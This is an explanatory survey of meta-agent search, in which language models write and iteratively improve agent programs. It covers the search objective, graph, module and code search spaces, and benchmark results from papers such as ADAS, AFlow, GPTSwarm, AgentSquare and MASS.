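# Automated search for AI agent designs by language models

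## What is meta-agent search, and what does it optimise?

Meta-agent search is a family of methods in which one language model writes programs that control how a language model solves tasks. Each program is tested on sample tasks, and the writing model sees earlier programs and their scores before it writes the next. An *agent* is a language model together with the program that prompts it, gives it tools and determines what happens next. People have mostly written such programs by hand, and the choice of program matters a good deal. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold performance gap on a single benchmark between programs that use the same model. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) proposed having a language model write the programs and described this as a new research area, ADAS.

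Suppose a model answers a hundred school maths questions, one attempt each, and gets 60 right. A second model is given this result and writes a short program. For each question, the program prompts the first model for five answers, a criticism of each, and a corrected version of each, then returns the most common corrected answer. The first model now gets 70 right. The model itself is unchanged, but each question takes fifteen model calls instead of one.

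The example's numbers are invented, but its design is realistic. Hu and colleagues ran a search on ARC, a set of grid puzzles. In its third round, the search produced a program that generates several answers, refines them and combines the best. Later programs in that run kept reusing this pattern.

The *executor* is the model that answers the maths questions. The *meta-agent*, which some papers call the proposer or the optimizer, is the model that writes the program. Each program it writes is a *candidate*. This candidate is a *workflow* because it fixes in advance which model calls happen, in what order and with which prompts. *Harness* (or scaffold) is the broader term for all the code around the executor, including its tools, memory and the logic that decides when to stop. A program that let the executor choose whether to run a calculator or look something up would be a harness but not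 a workflow in this narrow sense. The literature uses "workflow" more loosely. For example, *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to both fixed pipelines and more autonomous systems.

### Three parts and one objective

Hu and colleagues split any such method into a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. The search space is the set of designs the method can write. If the meta-agent may only reword the prompt, a program that generates five answers and takes a vote lies outside the space. The search algorithm chooses the next design based on those already tried. The evaluation function scores a candidate's behaviour, usually on accuracy, though it could also count cost, delay or safety.

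Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, put the objective in one line:

$$W^* = \arg\max_{W \in \mathcal{S}} G(W, T)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the search space, $W$ a design in it, $T$ the task and $G$ the evaluation function. The search wants the design $W^*$ with the highest score. Lee and colleagues spell out what the score is. In the same letters, their version reads:

$$G(W,T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T,\ \tau \sim p_M(W,x)}\,[\,r(\tau, x)\,]$$

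The executor $M$ works on a question $x$ from the pool of tasks within design $W$, producing a full record $\tau$ of the run. The scoring rule $r$ scores the run, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all questions and all possible runs, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. $M$ appears in the formula, but the maximisation is only over $W$. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, write the same objective and state explicitly that the harness is revised while the model stays fixed.

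Nobody can compute that average, so in practice a search runs each candidate on a sample of tasks, often a few dozen, and takes the mean score. The search directly optimises the score from those particular runs, and researchers hope that the true average improves with it.

The formula also ignores cost, so a program with fifteen calls beats a program with one call if it performs even slightly better. Yue and colleagues subtract a cost term, so that the search maximises $R - \lambda C$, where $R$ is quality, $C$ is cost and $\lambda$ sets how much quality a unit of cost cancels. If each extra call per question cancels one point of accuracy, the maths program has to gain more than fourteen points to score higher than the one-call program, and it gained ten. Lee and colleagues avoid choosing $\lambda$. Where cost matters, they keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on both accuracy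 and cost. Hu and colleagues optimised performance alone.

Yue and colleagues point out that the search works only if candidate designs run and the evaluation is reliable enough to separate good ones from bad. The search space also needs a built-in bias towards sensible designs. Otherwise most candidates are broken or incoherent, and the search uses its budget testing them.

### The common loop

Most methods share a loop that *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) calls "sample-evaluate-iterate". The loop works from an *archive* of earlier candidates and their scores, which usually starts with a few hand-made designs.

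1. A rule chooses what the meta-agent will see from the archive. It might show everything so far, only the original hand-made designs, or only the best few. El and colleagues compared these options, with seven designs on show in each of the two restricted versions.
2. The meta-agent writes a new candidate in code. In the system of Hu and colleagues it first describes the idea in words, and afterwards rereads its own draft twice, looking for mistakes and for too close a resemblance to earlier designs.
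3. If the code crashes, the meta-agent gets the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times in that system. Lee and colleagues instead check that a candidate has the right interface before they pay to evaluate it.
4. The executor runs inside the candidate on the sample tasks, and the evaluation function averages the results. Hu and colleagues spent most of their money at this step, on calls to the executor.
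5. The candidate goes into the archive with its score, and the next round begins.

Low-scoring designs go into the archive too, because a design that fails overall may contain an idea that a later one can use. Runs are short by machine learning standards. Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds on ARC and 30 on their other benchmarks, and a typical run by Lee and colleagues evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. The methods differ mainly in how they carry out the first two steps. Hu and colleagues' algorithm, Meta Agent Search, shows the meta-agent a growing list of past designs, while AFlow arranges past workflows in a tree.

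### The hand-made designs a search has to beat

A search is only interesting if it finds something better than what people had already written. Four hand-made designs serve as the usual comparison.

*Chain of thought* is the simplest. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave a model a few worked examples with the intermediate reasoning written out. The model then reasoned step by step on new questions and did much better. Hu and colleagues just instruct the model to think step by step.

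*Self-consistency*, or majority vote, samples several answers from the same model and keeps the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. With 40 samples per question, it raised the score of PaLM-540B, a Google model long since overtaken, from 56.5% to 74.4% on the school maths benchmark GSM8K. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a vote of five independent samples is right about 68% of the time, and a vote of 41 about 90%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the five-way vote lowers its accuracy to 32%. Voting can still help a model that is usually wrong if the question has many possible wrong answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of a model that is right only 30% of the time, where the correct answer still wins the vote because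 the errors are spread over many different answers. The method requires that separate samples can give the same answer, so it suits numbers and multiple choice but not essays.

In *self-refinement*, the model answers, criticises its answer and tries again. Hu and colleagues allow up to five rounds and stop early if the critic marks the answer correct, so each question takes 2 to 11 calls. Because the critic is the same model that wrote the answer, it may miss its own mistakes. *Debate* gives several copies of the model different roles, such as physics expert and chemistry expert, and has them argue for two rounds.

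Hu and colleagues ran all four with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to save money. The benchmarks in the table are DROP (reading comprehension, scored with partial credit), MGSM (school maths in several languages) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Design | DROP (F1) | MGSM (%) | GPQA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 64.2 ± 0.9 | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 29.2 ± 3.1 |
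| Self-consistency, 5 samples | 64.4 ± 0.8 | 28.2 ± 3.1 | 30.5 ± 3.2 |
| Self-refinement | 59.2 ± 0.9 | 27.5 ± 3.1 | 31.6 ± 3.2 |
| Debate | 60.6 ± 0.9 | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 31.4 ± 3.2 |

No design is best in every domain. Debate scores eleven points higher than chain of thought in maths but almost four points lower in reading, and the science results are too noisy to rank. Self-consistency gains almost nothing here, whereas Wang and colleagues reported a gain of nearly 18 points. The comparison is rough because the model and benchmark differ, but the vote here was also much smaller, with five samples instead of forty. Beating self-consistency can therefore mean rather different things depending on how many votes the baseline got.

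Besides comparing the search's results with the baselines, Hu and colleagues put the baselines into the archive as starting material. If the winning design can come from anywhere in the archive, it cannot score below the best baseline on the tasks that guide the search, though it could score lower on new tasks.

### Which tasks the search may see

The tasks therefore need to be divided into three sets. Results on the *search set* guide the search, and a *validation set* is used to choose among the finished candidates. The *held-out test set* is used for neither, so its score is the one worth reporting. The best of thirty candidates on the search set probably owes part of its lead to luck or to quirks of those particular questions, and only testing on new tasks can show how much.

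Papers use different names for the tasks that guide the search, which can be confusing. Hu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues call them "validation" tasks, while El and colleagues call them "training" tasks. Lee and colleagues call them the "search set" and stress that the meta-agent never sees test results. Kim and colleagues choose their winner by validation performance and then measure it on a separate test set.

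The search sets are often small. Hu and colleagues used 20 ARC puzzles for the search and 60 for the test. The corresponding numbers were 32 and 166 questions for GPQA, and 128 and 800 for each of their other benchmarks. With 20 puzzles, each one accounts for five percentage points of accuracy, although they ran each candidate five times to reduce noise. Zhang and colleagues used 20% of each benchmark for the search and 80% for the test. They then ran a blank starting workflow five times on the 20% and kept only the questions whose scores varied a lot. This saves money, since a question that always gets the same score provides little information for the search.

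Even careful work can fail to keep the validation and test sets separate. To find out whether their ARC designs would also help other executors, Hu and colleagues picked the three with the best *test* accuracy, though designs should be selected on a validation set. They then ran the new executors on the same puzzles.

### Where the idea came from

The three-part scheme predates language-model agents and comes from neural architecture search, which automates the design of neural networks. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, sorted that field by search space, search strategy and performance estimation, and Hu and colleagues model their formulation on such work. The big practical difference is that a candidate agent can run as soon as it is written, while the basic version of architecture search has to train every candidate network before scoring it. One landmark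 result obtained this way took 800 GPUs three to four weeks.

Work on architecture search also gives reason for caution about crediting the search algorithm for good results. Elsken and colleagues describe a comparison on an image benchmark in which random search reached about 4% error and more sophisticated algorithms reached about 3.5%, so much of the success came from the search space that people had designed beforehand.

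The idea of showing a language model its earlier attempts and their scores came from prompt optimisation. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave a model a list of earlier prompts sorted by score, along with a few sample questions, and asked for a better prompt. On GSM8K, the search found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for the standard "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for no instruction. The search could change only the wording of the prompt, not the program around it.

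The other half, writing programs, came from work such as FunSearch. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, paired a frozen language model with an automatic evaluator. The system stored working programs in a database, put two good ones into each new prompt and asked for a better version. People wrote the skeleton of the program, and the model rewrote only the critical function inside it. The system found a larger solution than any previously known to the eight-dimensional case of the cap set problem, a well-known question in combinatorics. Meta-agent search is close to this method, except that the programs it writes are agents that call a language model. It also has less feedback to work with, because FunSearch could check a proposed cap set exactly and drew on the order of a million samples, while a search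 over agents gets a few dozen candidates and a noisy score for each.

### Search is not training

Meta-agent search changes the text and code around the executor. Unlike training, it leaves the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, unchanged. The search adds no facts to the model, so any gain has to come from how the program uses it, for example by giving it more attempts, better-chosen information or a tool, or by checking its answer. Because the search doesn't need access to the weights, anyone who can send requests to a model can run one.

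Some methods train models as well as searching for designs. Some researchers train the meta-agent to write better workflows, while the executor's weights can stay fixed. *BayesFlow* (2026) separates these training-based methods from training-free ones, which improve designs by prompting alone. *AgentFactory* (2026) describes a pipeline that optimises the underlying models along with the workflow. A higher score from that pipeline could come from a better program, a better model or both, and finding out which requires a separate experiment.

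## Which agent designs can a search reach: graphs, modules or code?

A search that can only reword prompts cannot change the program around them, so researchers have tried three ways of representing agent designs that let a search change more. *GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents an agent as a graph of operations. *AgentSquare* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses four kinds of interchangeable module, and Meta Agent Search (Hu and colleagues) uses Python code. The table shows what each search can change.

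| | Graph (GPTSwarm) | Modules (AgentSquare) | Code (Meta Agent Search) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel branches | Yes, by choosing edges | Only inside a module | Yes |
| If-then choices | No | Only inside a module | Yes |
| Loops | No, only copies of a step in a row | One fixed outer loop, others inside a module | Yes, including endless ones |
| New tools | No | No, a module picks from a fixed pool | Yes, if the meta-agent writes them |
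| New prompts | By a separate procedure | By rewriting a module | Yes |

The entries describe only the search, and the software around it can often do more. A person can put any code in a GPTSwarm node. One GPTSwarm agent, for example, rewrites a program that fails its tests, but Zhuge and colleagues wrote that behaviour by hand, and the search over edges cannot change it.

### Graphs

In GPTSwarm, a node is one operation, such as a model call or a web search. An edge carries one node's text output to another node. Every node also receives the original question, and one output node gives the answer. An agent is a small graph of these nodes, and a *swarm* is several agents joined by further edges. The search decides only which edges run between agents and leaves the graph inside each agent unchanged.

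Zhuge and colleagues allow only graphs without cycles, in which no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. The program can then run the nodes in order, each one after everything it depends on. But a design can't contain a loop, so five rounds of revision need five copies of the revising node in a row, and all five run even if the first draft was right.

With $d$ possible edges, each either in or out, there are $2^d$ edge sets, minus those that contain a cycle. One experiment had six single-node agents and 36 possible edges, which gives about 69 billion sets before subtracting those with cycles. Another had fourteen agents and 196 possible edges, or about $10^{59}$ sets by the same count. Scoring one graph takes several model calls, so nobody can try them all.

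GPTSwarm instead gives each possible edge $i$ a probability $\theta_i$ of being in the graph, and looks for the probabilities that produce the best average score:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{G \sim D_\theta}[\,u(G)\,]$$

Here $G$ is a graph, $u(G)$ is its score on the task, and $D_\theta$ is the distribution over graphs that the edge probabilities define. To sample a graph, the program goes through the possible edges in order. It skips any edge that would create a cycle and includes each of the others with its own probability.

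Ordinary calculus can't give the slope of this average, because the score depends on text that a language model writes. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule from 1992, estimates the slope from samples:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\,u(G)\,] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \hat u(G_m)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(G_m)$$

The method draws $M$ graphs and measures a score $\hat u(G_m)$ for each. The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(G_m)$ is the direction that changes the probabilities to make graph $G_m$ more likely. Multiplying it by the score moves the probabilities further toward graphs with higher positive scores and away from graphs with negative scores. For an edge that closes no cycle, its component is $1/\theta_i$ if the graph contains the edge and $-1/(1-\theta_i)$ if it doesn't. The method then adds the estimated slope, times a small learning rate $\alpha$, to the probabilities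 and draws new graphs.

### One update on three nodes

Suppose node A drafts an answer, node B checks it and node C gives the final answer. The possible edges are A→B, A→C and B→C, so there are eight possible graphs, none with a cycle. Every edge starts with a probability of 0.5. At that probability, the direction is +2 for an edge that is included in the graph and −2 for one that is left out. The method draws four graphs, tries each on one question, and uses a learning rate of 0.1. Each graph scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method then subtracts 0.4 from every score, as Zhuge and colleagues do in one of their experiments.

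| Sampled graph | A→B | A→C | B→C | Answer | Score minus 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | in | in | in | right | 0.6 |
| 2 | out | in | in | right | 0.6 |
| 3 | in | in | out | wrong | −0.4 |
| 4 | in | out | out | wrong | −0.4 |
| New probability | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.60 | | |

For B→C the sum over the four graphs is $0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.6 \cdot 2 + (-0.4)(-2) + (-0.4)(-2) = 4$. Dividing by four and multiplying by 0.1 gives a rise of 0.10. B→C gains most because it was in both successes and neither failure. A→C gains less because it was also in one of the failures. Without the subtraction, the two failures would have contributed nothing and both edges would have risen to 0.60. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the update on average, but a well-chosen one makes the update vary less from sample to sample.

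The probability of A→B falls, although it makes little sense for a checker never to see the draft. With only four questions, the drop may be bad luck that later rounds correct. Only more rounds can show this, because no language model looks at the graphs and a failed run yields only a number. GPTSwarm's edge search is therefore more a forerunner of meta-agent search than an example of it. Hu and colleagues raise a related objection that a search in a custom format such as graphs may be much less efficient than a search in code, because it can't draw on what language models already know about programming.

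A separate procedure optimises the prompts. Each node has a short description of its job and a log of its inputs and outputs. An "improver" uses these to propose a better prompt for that node while the other prompts stay fixed. The experiments used a simple improver. For programming tasks, it tried adding worked examples from recently solved problems, up to four per node, and kept whichever set of examples did better on the node's last ten inputs. A more complex improver could use a language model to rewrite instructions, like the prompt optimiser of Yang and colleagues.

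### How much the edges were worth

The original experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo and are now mainly of historical interest. The main test of the edge search used small crosswords. Zhuge and colleagues connected three agents with different solving strategies, started every edge at a probability of 10%, and made ten updates of 20 graphs each. The share of correct words rose from 46.5% to 57.5%. The final graphs also had more edges and so used more computation, but random graphs with the same average number of edges, about 33, scored 51.0%.

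That leaves 6.5 points for choosing the right edges. The standard errors of the two scores are 2.8 and 5.5 points, so this lead is only about one standard error of the difference. The search and the final score also used the same 20 puzzles, and the scoring used the answer key to pick the best of all the solutions a graph returned. Adding worked examples to the prompts afterwards raised the score to 66.8%, a further gain almost as large as the whole gain from the edge search.

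Another experiment mixed equal numbers of honest agents and agents instructed to lie, and had them answer multiple-choice questions by majority vote. After 200 updates, the search had largely neutralised the liars, and accuracy was back to about the level of one honest agent. It rose no higher, which Zhuge and colleagues attribute to the honest agents all having the same prompt. Seven agents with different roles beat the single agent by 2.1 points, give or take 1.1. The paper's more striking results came without the edge search. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, a single agent went from 76% to 88% through prompt examples alone. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, seven agents and a vote nearly doubled GPT-4-Turbo's average score without any optimisation.

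*Multi-Agent Design* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) more directly compared optimising edges with optimising prompts. It tested GPTSwarm and its own method, MASS, on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. The paper reports that edge search mostly turned a fully connected graph into a sparser one that was cheaper to run, and that optimising prompts improved accuracy more. The figures below are percentages on 100 test questions per benchmark. MATH is a set of competition problems.

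| Design | MATH, Pro | HumanEval, Pro | MATH, Flash | HumanEval, Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 71.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 75.7 |
| Self-consistency, 9 samples | 77.3 | 86.0 | 69.3 | 77.7 |
| GPTSwarm | 76.0 | 85.0 | 61.0 | 73.0 |
| MASS | 84.7 | 91.7 | 81.0 | 84.7 |

GPTSwarm scores lower than a plain nine-way vote in every column. With 100 questions, a gap of one or two points is not meaningful, but the eight-point gap on MATH with Flash is harder to attribute to chance. A competitor ran GPTSwarm for this comparison, so the results call for some caution.

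MASS searches a much smaller space. A design specifies how many answers to generate in parallel, how many rounds of self-criticism and debate to run, and, for some tasks, whether to summarise the text or run code. These steps, called blocks, have a fixed order. For maths, three blocks with five settings each give at most 125 designs. MASS first tunes each block's prompts separately, including worked examples, then tries ten designs, and finally tunes all the prompts of the best one together. When choosing designs to try, it samples helpful blocks more often, though there may be few of them. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts, debate added 3% and the other blocks gave no improvement or made results worse.

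The design the search found for MATH generates nine answers in parallel, with no self-criticism or debate. This is self-consistency, which scored 77.3 in the table and 84.7 with tuned prompts. The structure is nearly identical, so I think most of the seven-point gain came from the prompts and the worked examples in them.

On other tasks, the effects of structure and prompts are harder to separate. Averaged over eight benchmarks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, tuning the prompt of a single agent added about 4 points. Replacing that agent with the best tuned block added another 7, arranging the blocks added 3, and the final round of tuning added about 1. The 7-point step changes both structure and prompts, since the best block may be a debate between agents, so the averages don't show how much each contributed.

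Later work casts doubt even on the savings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested GPTSwarm and four other methods with the same agents, prompts and starting graphs, in 20 combinations of graph and benchmark. GPTSwarm left the number of prompt tokens almost unchanged, even on fully connected graphs. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on average, compared with 0.1 for random graphs with the same number of edges. Most of that fall comes from one case, in which the agents formed a chain. The search cut a few edges that the answer had to pass through, and accuracy on school maths dropped by 86 points. The average loss over the other 19 cases was about 0.4 points. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones might behave differently.

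GPTSwarm remains a common baseline, sometimes with little training data. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) gives it 40 to 80 training queries, with 20 graphs per update. If each graph uses one query, as in the crossword experiment, that allows two to four updates, compared with ten in the original. *Adaptive Orchestration of Modular Generative Information Access Systems* (2025) criticizes the search for ending with one static graph, which sends easy and hard questions along the same route.

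### Modules

AgentSquare starts from agents that people have already published. Shang and colleagues took 16 of them apart and sorted the pieces into four slots:

- *Planning* splits a task into smaller ones.
- *Reasoning* solves the smaller tasks one at a time.
- *Tool use* picks a tool from a fixed pool when the model's own knowledge runs out.
- *Memory* stores observations and retrieves them later.

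Every module in a slot takes the same kind of input and returns the same kind of output, so any planning module works with any memory module. The 16 agents yield 1,050 combinations of modules. Every candidate runs its modules in the same loop. It plans, works through the subtasks, acts, and replans if something goes wrong, until the task is done or the attempts run out.

The search alternates between two steps. In *recombination*, a language model uses the task description, the available modules and the scores of earlier combinations to propose several new agents. Each proposal swaps modules in the current agent, for example keeping the planner and memory but replacing the reasoning module. In *module evolution*, a language model writes the code of a new module, which joins the pool for later recombination. The space is therefore larger than 1,050 designs, but every new module still has to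 fit one of the four slots. A design in which two agents debate would have to fit inside a single reasoning module.

Testing agents on tasks with many steps is expensive. Running a simple chain-of-thought agent with GPT-4o on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, cost about $60. AgentSquare therefore has a language model predict the scores of recombined agents from earlier results, at about 0.025% of the cost. It still tests agents that contain newly written modules by running them, because there are no earlier results to predict from.

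The results below are for GPT-4o, with a maximum score of 1. The hand-made row shows the best score among twelve agents on each benchmark. All the searches ran for the same number of iterations.

| | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | M3Tool | TravelPlanner | PDDL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best hand-made agent | 0.519 | 0.567 | 0.776 | 0.475 | 0.540 | 0.616 |
| Meta Agent Search | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 | 0.475 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
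| Random recombination | 0.533 | 0.620 | 0.704 | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.660 |
| AgentSquare | 0.607 | 0.695 | 0.781 | 0.524 | 0.583 | 0.669 |

Random recombination beats Meta Agent Search on four of the six benchmarks. Elsken and colleagues described something similar in neural architecture search, where a well-designed search space accounted for much of the performance. AgentSquare's own search improves on random recombination by a lot on WebShop and ALFWorld, but by very little on PDDL, a set of planning games. The scores have no error margins, so the small differences may be noise.

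Removing recombination reduced performance more than removing module evolution on five of the six benchmarks. Both steps contributed to the best ALFWorld agent, which combined an existing memory module from Generative Agents, a simulation of human behaviour, with newly written planning and reasoning modules.

### Code

Python is Turing complete, so it can express any computation that any other programming language can. An agent is a program that calls a language model, so a search over Python programs can in principle reach every possible agent, with any prompts, tools and control flow. Hu and colleagues call this approach promising but unexplored and argue that it deserves more study. Shang and colleagues describe their modular space as a subset of the code space, and say that Meta Agent Search could in principle find more sophisticated agents but might need more iterations.

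The argument is correct about which designs a search could write, but it doesn't show how likely any particular design is. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a design as good as some target. Thirty independent attempts then have a 26% chance of producing at least one. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, that falls to 3%. Real attempts aren't independent, since the meta-agent sees earlier results, but a run of 25 or 30 rounds still tests only 25 or 30 new designs. In practice, the designs a search reaches depend mainly on which programs its meta-agent tends to write.

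Zhou and colleagues ran Meta Agent Search for 30 rounds with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both meta-agent and executor, and it scored 80.0 on MATH. The MASS design that scored 84.7 generates nine answers with a tuned prompt and then takes a vote. This needs only a few lines of Python, so the design was within Meta Agent Search's search space. Over eight benchmarks, Meta Agent Search averaged 69.7, slightly below the 70.3 of hand-made debate, which was one of the designs in its starting archive. Zhou and colleagues observe that the meta-agent kept proposing complicated structures without improving the prompts.

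Part of the reason may be that Hu and colleagues tell the meta-agent to propose "interestingly new agents", take inspiration from academic papers and replace any draft that isn't novel enough. These instructions come close to discouraging an old structure with a better prompt, even though that was the best design found on MATH in this comparison.

The code around the meta-agent also affects which designs it writes. Hu and colleagues say that writing everything from scratch would be inefficient, so they supply a framework of under 100 lines with functions for calling the model and formatting prompts. The meta-agent fills in a single function, `forward`, which receives the task and returns the answer. For the ARC grid puzzles, they also supply functions that test a proposed solution program, which makes it easy to write designs that test and revise their solutions. The prompt also lists common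 coding mistakes to avoid. This support makes some designs far easier to write than others, though it rules none out in theory. The search does not choose the executor model, and Hu and colleagues leave a choice among several models to future work.

Hu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5 favour code. Optimising only the prompt scored 30.6% on multilingual school maths, while searching over code scored 53.4%. These results do not necessarily contradict those of MASS, because the two prompt optimisers differ. Hu and colleagues' optimiser changes only the wording of the instructions, whereas MASS also chooses worked examples. When Zhou and colleagues put a wording-only optimiser into MASS, its score on MATH with Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 81.0 to 73.3. How well prompt search compares with the alternatives therefore depends on what it can put into the prompt.

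Letting a search write loops also creates a risk that a workflow will never finish. AFlow also writes workflows in code, though it builds them around ready-made operators. When Zhou and colleagues ran it with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the executor, they got no result on two of the eight benchmarks because the runs got stuck in endless loops. A graph without cycles can't fail this way unless one of its nodes gets stuck in a loop.

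Hu and colleagues argue for code partly because it is Turing complete, but their better arguments are that people can read and debug it, it can call existing software libraries, and language models have been trained extensively to write it. These are reasons to expect a meta-agent to write good designs within a few dozen attempts. Hu and colleagues also suggested supplying more ready-made parts, such as search engines and document retrieval, which would make useful designs easier to reach, although Python could already express them. Later searches go further and let a coding agent rewrite the full harness.

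## How does Meta Agent Search write new agents from an archive?

Python can express any agent, so the designs that Meta Agent Search finds depend on what its meta-agent reads before writing them. Hu and colleagues include the full archive in each prompt, with the code and score of every design so far. They don't use a rule to select one design to build on, and instead rely on the meta-agent to identify which old ideas are worth reusing.

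### One round of the search

The archive starts with hand-made designs, five for ARC and seven for the other benchmarks. They include the four introduced earlier and "quality-diversity", which prompts the model to give several different answers and then combines them.

Every design is a Python function called `forward`. A shortened self-refinement agent, with a single round of criticism, looks like this:

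```python
def forward(self, taskInfo):
    solver = FM_Module(['thinking', 'answer'], 'Solver')
    critic = FM_Module(['feedback', 'correct'], 'Critic')
    thinking, answer = solver([taskInfo], 'Reason first, then answer.')
    feedback, correct = critic([taskInfo, answer], 'Look for errors.')
    if correct.content != 'True':
        thinking, answer = solver([taskInfo, answer, feedback], 'Try again.')
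    return answer
```

`FM_Module`, part of the small framework that Hu and colleagues supply, wraps a call to the executor and gives it a name, an optional role such as "Physics Expert" and a list of fields that the reply must contain. The framework labels each reply with its author and inserts the labelled texts into the next prompt, so sending one module's answer to another takes a single line of code. One agent from the searches makes 21 model calls in about 35 lines. Four expert modules answer, the other three criticize each answer, all four revise, and one last call makes the final decision.

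The meta-agent reads the framework, the archive, and a short description of the benchmark with one sample question. It replies with its reasoning, a name for the new agent, and the code. It then reviews the draft twice. In the first review, it compares the draft with the archive, replaces it if the idea is not interesting enough, and looks for bugs and improvements. In the second, it only checks for common coding mistakes listed in the prompt. Both reviews happen before any test, so the meta-agent can discard a promising but familiar design before it gets a score.

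Testing, repair and storage then follow the common loop. The only test result the meta-agent receives is the overall score, so it has no information about which questions the agent got wrong, or how. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this discards a lot of information, and suggest letting the meta-agent read detailed logs.

### How the best ARC agent came about

In each ARC puzzle, the executor is given a few pairs of input and output grids and has to work out the rule that connects them, then apply it to a new grid. Hu and colleagues used only puzzles with grids of at most five by five cells. The executor wrote the rule as a program, which the agent could test on the example pairs. GPT-4o designed the agents over 25 rounds, and the agents ran on GPT-3.5.

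The best agent works as follows:

1. It generates five programs and keeps those that solve at least one example pair.
2. For each survivor, one call writes "human-like" feedback on common mistakes. Three more calls give feedback as experts on efficiency, readability and simplicity.
3. It revises each survivor three times using this feedback.
4. It ranks the results by how many example pairs they solve and gives the top three to a final call, which writes the program that produces the answer.

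If all five programs survive, this takes 41 model calls per puzzle. The agent solved 13.7% (±3.9 points) of the test puzzles, compared with 8.0% (±3.2 points) for self-consistency, the best hand-made design.

Hu and colleagues trace the final agent's design to four earlier ones. Its pattern of generating, refining and combining answers came from round 3. Feedback from diverse sources appeared in round 5, experts who judge specific qualities in round 11, and simulated human feedback in round 12. The agents that introduced these kinds of feedback did not score highly at the time. Hu and colleagues call such designs *stepping stones* and compare combining them to crossover in evolution.

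This is a reasonable reading of the search history, but they report no test of the agent with any of these parts removed. The published code also gives a reason to doubt that the feedback helped much. Before each revision, the program merges all the feedback into one text, splits it into single words and puts the words into a Python set to remove repetition. A set has no order, so the revising call gets the unique words in a jumble, including those from the results of running the program on the examples. GPT-3.5 may still have been able to use some of this. But keeping the programs that solve the most examples works regardless of what the experts write, and it may account for much of the gain.

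The agents are also built from familiar components, despite the instruction to propose "interestingly new" agents. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) found the same in a related setting, where AI agents designed algorithms for six tasks. In that study, 95.3% of the component choices already appeared in human work, and only 3.2% of the methods fell outside the range of designs it had mapped.

### Results with GPT-3.5

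The search ran for 30 rounds on the four question-answering benchmarks, with the same two models. One of them, the MMLU benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| | DROP (F1) | MGSM (%) | MMLU (%) | GPQA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best hand-made design | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 31.6 ± 3.2 |
| Prompt optimisation | 69.1 ± 0.9 | 30.6 ± 3.2 | 67.6 ± 3.2 | 32.9 ± 3.2 |
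| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 |
| Meta Agent Search, empty archive | 73.9 ± 0.9 | 67.5 ± 3.3 | 68.5 ± 3.3 | 32.7 ± 3.2 |

The gains over the best hand-made design are 13.6 points in reading comprehension and 14.4 in maths, but only 3 to 4 points on MMLU and GPQA, where the confidence intervals overlap. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 often lacked the knowledge to answer the MMLU and GPQA questions, and no program built around the model could supply it. In reading and maths, the model mostly made mistakes that a better procedure could catch.

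The last row comes from searches that started without any hand-made designs. The agents they found still beat every hand-made design, and on MGSM the search with an empty archive did 14 points better than the seeded one. Hu and colleagues guess that without examples to imitate, the meta-agent tried a wider range of approaches. The difference could also be luck, since the confidence intervals show only how precisely the test measured one finished agent, not how much a second search would differ from the first.

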